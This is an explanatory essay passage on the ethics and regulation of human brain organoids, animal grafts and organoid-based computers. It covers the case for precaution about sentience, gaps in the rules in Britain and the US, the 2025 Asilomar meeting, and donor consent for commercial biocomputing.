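Jonathan Birch argues that once sentience is a realistic possibility, we should take proportionate precautions without waiting for proof. Britain has done something similar for octopuses, crabs and their relatives. Birch and colleagues assessed these species against eight anatomical and behavioural criteria, and their review influenced a law that recognises the animals as sentient. Birch and Heather Browning have suggested extending animal research laws to cover organoids.

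The behavioural criteria would be little use for an organoid, which can't protect an injury or avoid a place where it was hurt. Julian Koplin and Julian Savulescu have suggested basing limits on the age of the fetus an organoid resembles. That would be easier to apply but could mislead, because an organoid can match a fetal brain's gene activity without having the same connections.

Precautions can also prevent research that would help patients. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics describes how researchers used assembloids to study Timothy syndrome, the genetic condition that Revah and colleagues also studied in rats. The researchers saw neurons migrating abnormally, which nobody can watch in a living fetus, and found a drug that corrected the problem in the tissue. The drug is now in safety tests in animals. If joining brain regions had been banned ten years ago, researchers could not have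 done this work.

Stanford University's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026) reports that advocates for families affected by conditions such as Rett syndrome and Alzheimer's disease want oversight strong enough to prevent an ethical failure that could derail the research, but they don't want the research to slow down.

Most precautions are much less restrictive than a ban. A review committee might ask whether a study of pain signals needs the cortical organoid at the end of the chain. If it does, the review delays the study somewhat; otherwise, the researchers can use simpler tissue. Such a review seems worthwhile even if the chance of sentience is small.

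Christopher Wood goes further in Live Science's *Tiny 'brains' grown in the lab could become conscious and feel pain*, arguing that people who deny that organoids could be conscious should bear the burden of proof. That standard would be almost impossible to meet, since nobody can prove that heart tissue has no experience either.

McKeown (2023) explains in *Cerebral Organoid Research Ethics and Pinning the Tail on the Donkey* that researchers might have to create organoids that suffer in order to learn which ones can. But without that knowledge, they might cause suffering by accident and never notice. Tests developed on people, such as PCI, don't remove the dilemma, because they may not work on organoids.

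### Creating experience on purpose

For most organoid researchers, experience in the tissue would be an unwanted side effect. Someone studying how neurons migrate, for example, can leave out a brain region that makes the tissue more likely to feel something. Researchers trying to build a machine with human-like experience can't take that precaution, because they want the features that create the risk. They would also see signs of experience as progress, while the researcher studying migration would see them as a reason to stop.

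If the project succeeded, it would create a subject with interests of its own. Human-like experience includes pain and distress, and nobody knows how to leave them out. Discover's *Artificial Brains May Pose a Startling Ethical Dilemma* quotes the Stanford law professor Henry Greely: "In a vat, no one can hear you scream." A culture can't cry out or limp as an injured animal can.

Andrea Lavazza has doubts about experimenting on organoids that may be conscious, but he told Live Science that he doesn't think growing conscious ones would be unethical, because scientists already experiment on conscious animals such as mice. By the same comparison, researchers would have to justify harming a conscious organoid and limit its pain, as they must with mice. They know a good deal about what hurts a mouse and which drugs help, but they wouldn't know this about the organoid.

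They would also need to show that the machine's experience was useful for something. A biological computer that recognises speech or steers a robot is just as useful whether or not it feels anything. Studying consciousness might be a good enough reason, but saving electricity probably wouldn't be.

### Rules for tissue in a dish

The International Society for Stem Cell Research publishes guidelines that universities, funders and journals use around the world. The guidelines require only reporting for some types of work, require specialist review for others, and prohibit others. According to Stanford University, research on organoids in a dish needs only to be reported, however complex the organoids are.

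According to Live Science, the society's reason is that there is currently "no biological evidence" of concerns such as consciousness or pain. In the latest revision, from 2025, the society tells researchers to watch for ethical issues as organoids mature for longer or laboratories join several together, but leaves researchers to decide when such an issue has arisen.

The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published a report on organoids, grafts and chimeras in 2021. Lavazza and Chinaia note that it identified no need for new rules. The report was a one-time assessment, and the academies will write another only if someone commissions and pays for it.

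In Britain, the Human Tissue Act covers the collection and storage of donated cells but not material that laboratories create from them outside the body, such as brain organoids. The American system has a similar gap. In The Scientist's *As Neural Organoid Research Accelerates, Scientists Discuss Ethics*, Greely points out that one kind of committee protects human research subjects and another protects animals, but an organoid is neither.

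In Stanford Law School's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions*, he gives an example of why this could matter. Twenty connected organoids might be about the size of a mouse brain, yet only the mouse would have legal protection. With one to two million neurons each, the organoids would have 20 to 40 million in total, compared with about 70 million in a mouse, though the organoids' neurons might not form a working brain as the mouse's do.

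### Rules for human tissue in animals

The law regulates a graft more closely than an organoid in a dish because the graft is inside a protected animal. British researchers need licences for the project, the people involved and the laboratory, and a local committee reviews the animals' welfare.

In 2011 the Academy of Medical Sciences proposed three categories for British research that puts human material into animals. The lowest-risk work needs only the usual licence. Work that might make an animal's brain function in a more "human-like" way also needs specialist scrutiny. The last category is for experiments that lack a compelling scientific justification or raise very strong ethical concerns. The guidance, which the Home Office endorsed in 2016, doesn't define "human-like" or discuss organoids.

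Animal welfare committees usually judge an experiment by what the species can normally feel. Participants at the Asilomar meeting pointed out that a graft might change what an animal can feel. Revah and colleagues' rats behaved much like other rats, which is reassuring about those grafts, but larger grafts or grafts in monkeys might have different effects. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics wants the Home Office to update its guidance to cover organoids.

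### The meeting at Asilomar

Sergiu Pașca and Greely brought about 70 scientists, ethicists, lawyers, patient advocates, editors and journalists to Asilomar, California, in November 2025. They chose the place where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the safety of combining DNA from different organisms.

Stanford University reports that the participants agreed the field needs continuous monitoring, better communication with the public, and guidance that anticipates problems. They didn't try to settle whether organoids could become sentient. One group observed that nobody knows how much organoid research is being done, because no central record exists.

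They generally preferred flexible guidance to binding regulation, and didn't decide who should run the system or pay for it. The meeting's report recommends spending two or three years on draft guidelines, a monitoring system and a design for a permanent organisation. Journals could help enforce the guidelines by asking authors for proof of ethical review, and funders could make compliance a condition of their grants. This might work well for universities, but a company that uses private money and keeps its results secret doesn't need grants or journals.

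### Are the claims for tissue computers inflated?

Thomas Hartung and Lena Smirnova at Johns Hopkins University use the term "organoid intelligence" for their work on learning and computing with organoids. The US National Science Foundation and the military research agency DARPA have put millions of dollars into computing with organoids. Lifeboat Foundation's *Brain organoid pioneers fear inflated claims about biocomputing could backfire* reports that the scientists who first developed brain organoids to study disease did not welcome this.

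These critics worry that talk of intelligent or sentient tissue will frighten the public and lead to rules that also restrict medical research. The dispute over "sentience" in the Pong paper suggests that their concern about language is reasonable. But they also want to protect their own research, so they might play down a real risk, just as someone selling a computer might exaggerate what it can do.

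News coverage, like company claims, is sometimes exaggerated. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics cites a headline about a tiny brain with eye-like structures that "see" light, when the study had shown only that the tissue responded to light. It also cites a 2022 analysis of worldwide news coverage, which found that most articles were neutral and that the rest tended to be either alarmist or too optimistic about treatments.

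Hartung told JMIR, a medical publisher, that the experiments are still very far from raising real issues for ethicists, though an ethicist attends all of his laboratory's meetings. That is a sensible precaution, but it's hard to advertise organoids as the beginning of a new kind of intelligence while maintaining that the ethical questions are a long way off.

### Donors who may not know

In July 2026, Nature's *Researchers are building computers that run on brain organoids* warned that people who donate tissue for biomedical research may not know that their cells are being used in biological computers. This can happen without anyone breaking a promise, because stem cells can last indefinitely, and someone who agreed to "future research" years ago may have cells in a device that nobody had imagined at the time.

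Contacting these donors again would be difficult, since many laboratories don't have their names and some donors don't want to hear from researchers. A donor who objects may also be too late to withdraw, because a laboratory may be unable to remove the donor's contribution once it has made a line of stem cells.

One alternative is dynamic consent, in which donors receive updates and can change their choices. Donors can also consent to a system of oversight instead of to particular studies, although this wouldn't satisfy people who want to know exactly what will happen to their cells. A third option is to offer a list of uses at the start, so that a donor could accept disease research but refuse grafts in animals or commercial computing. A short list would probably solve most of the problem for new donors, because grafts and computing are now foreseeable uses, but it wouldn't help people whose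 cells are already in use.

### What the rules leave open for commercial devices

Cortical Labs sells its CL1 for about $35,000, and FinalSpark rents access to its cultures for about $1,000 a month. If a donor in Britain gives skin cells, a company in Switzerland grows them into organoids, and a customer in a third country stimulates them over the internet, British law covers the donation but not the organoids. A university might review the customer's experiment, but a private customer may have no ethics committee. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics notes that FinalSpark's users don't have to disclose their plans.

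The customer could therefore give a culture unpredictable pulses for weeks, and perhaps nobody else would know why. With present tissue, this is very unlikely to hurt anything. But nobody has a clear duty to notice when a later product becomes more likely to feel something, or to decide whether the company should then stop renting it out. Nor is it clear who would have to keep such a culture alive or decide when to end its life. Both companies work with bioethicists, according to JMIR, but no rule requires them to follow the advice.

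Ownership is also unsettled. Donors may have no claim on the profits from a computer that contains cells with their DNA, and existing consent forms may not mention that donated cells could be used this way.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics considers new legislation premature because current organoids are too simple, but it wants the government to keep the need for legislation under review. It proposes a framework for identifying tissue that might be sentient, and work with such tissue could then face an additional ethical review. The factors would include the purpose of the work and whether a connection to a computer lets the tissue interact with its surroundings. Both factors would probably apply to a project that aimed at human-like experience.

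Tissue banks could apply some pressure in the meantime. The council recommends that they refuse requests from abroad if the intended use wouldn't meet British legal or ethical standards. A bank could also require any company it supplies to disclose its customers' experiments. But companies don't have to use a bank, because a specialist laboratory can buy a kit and make stem cells from a volunteer's blood.
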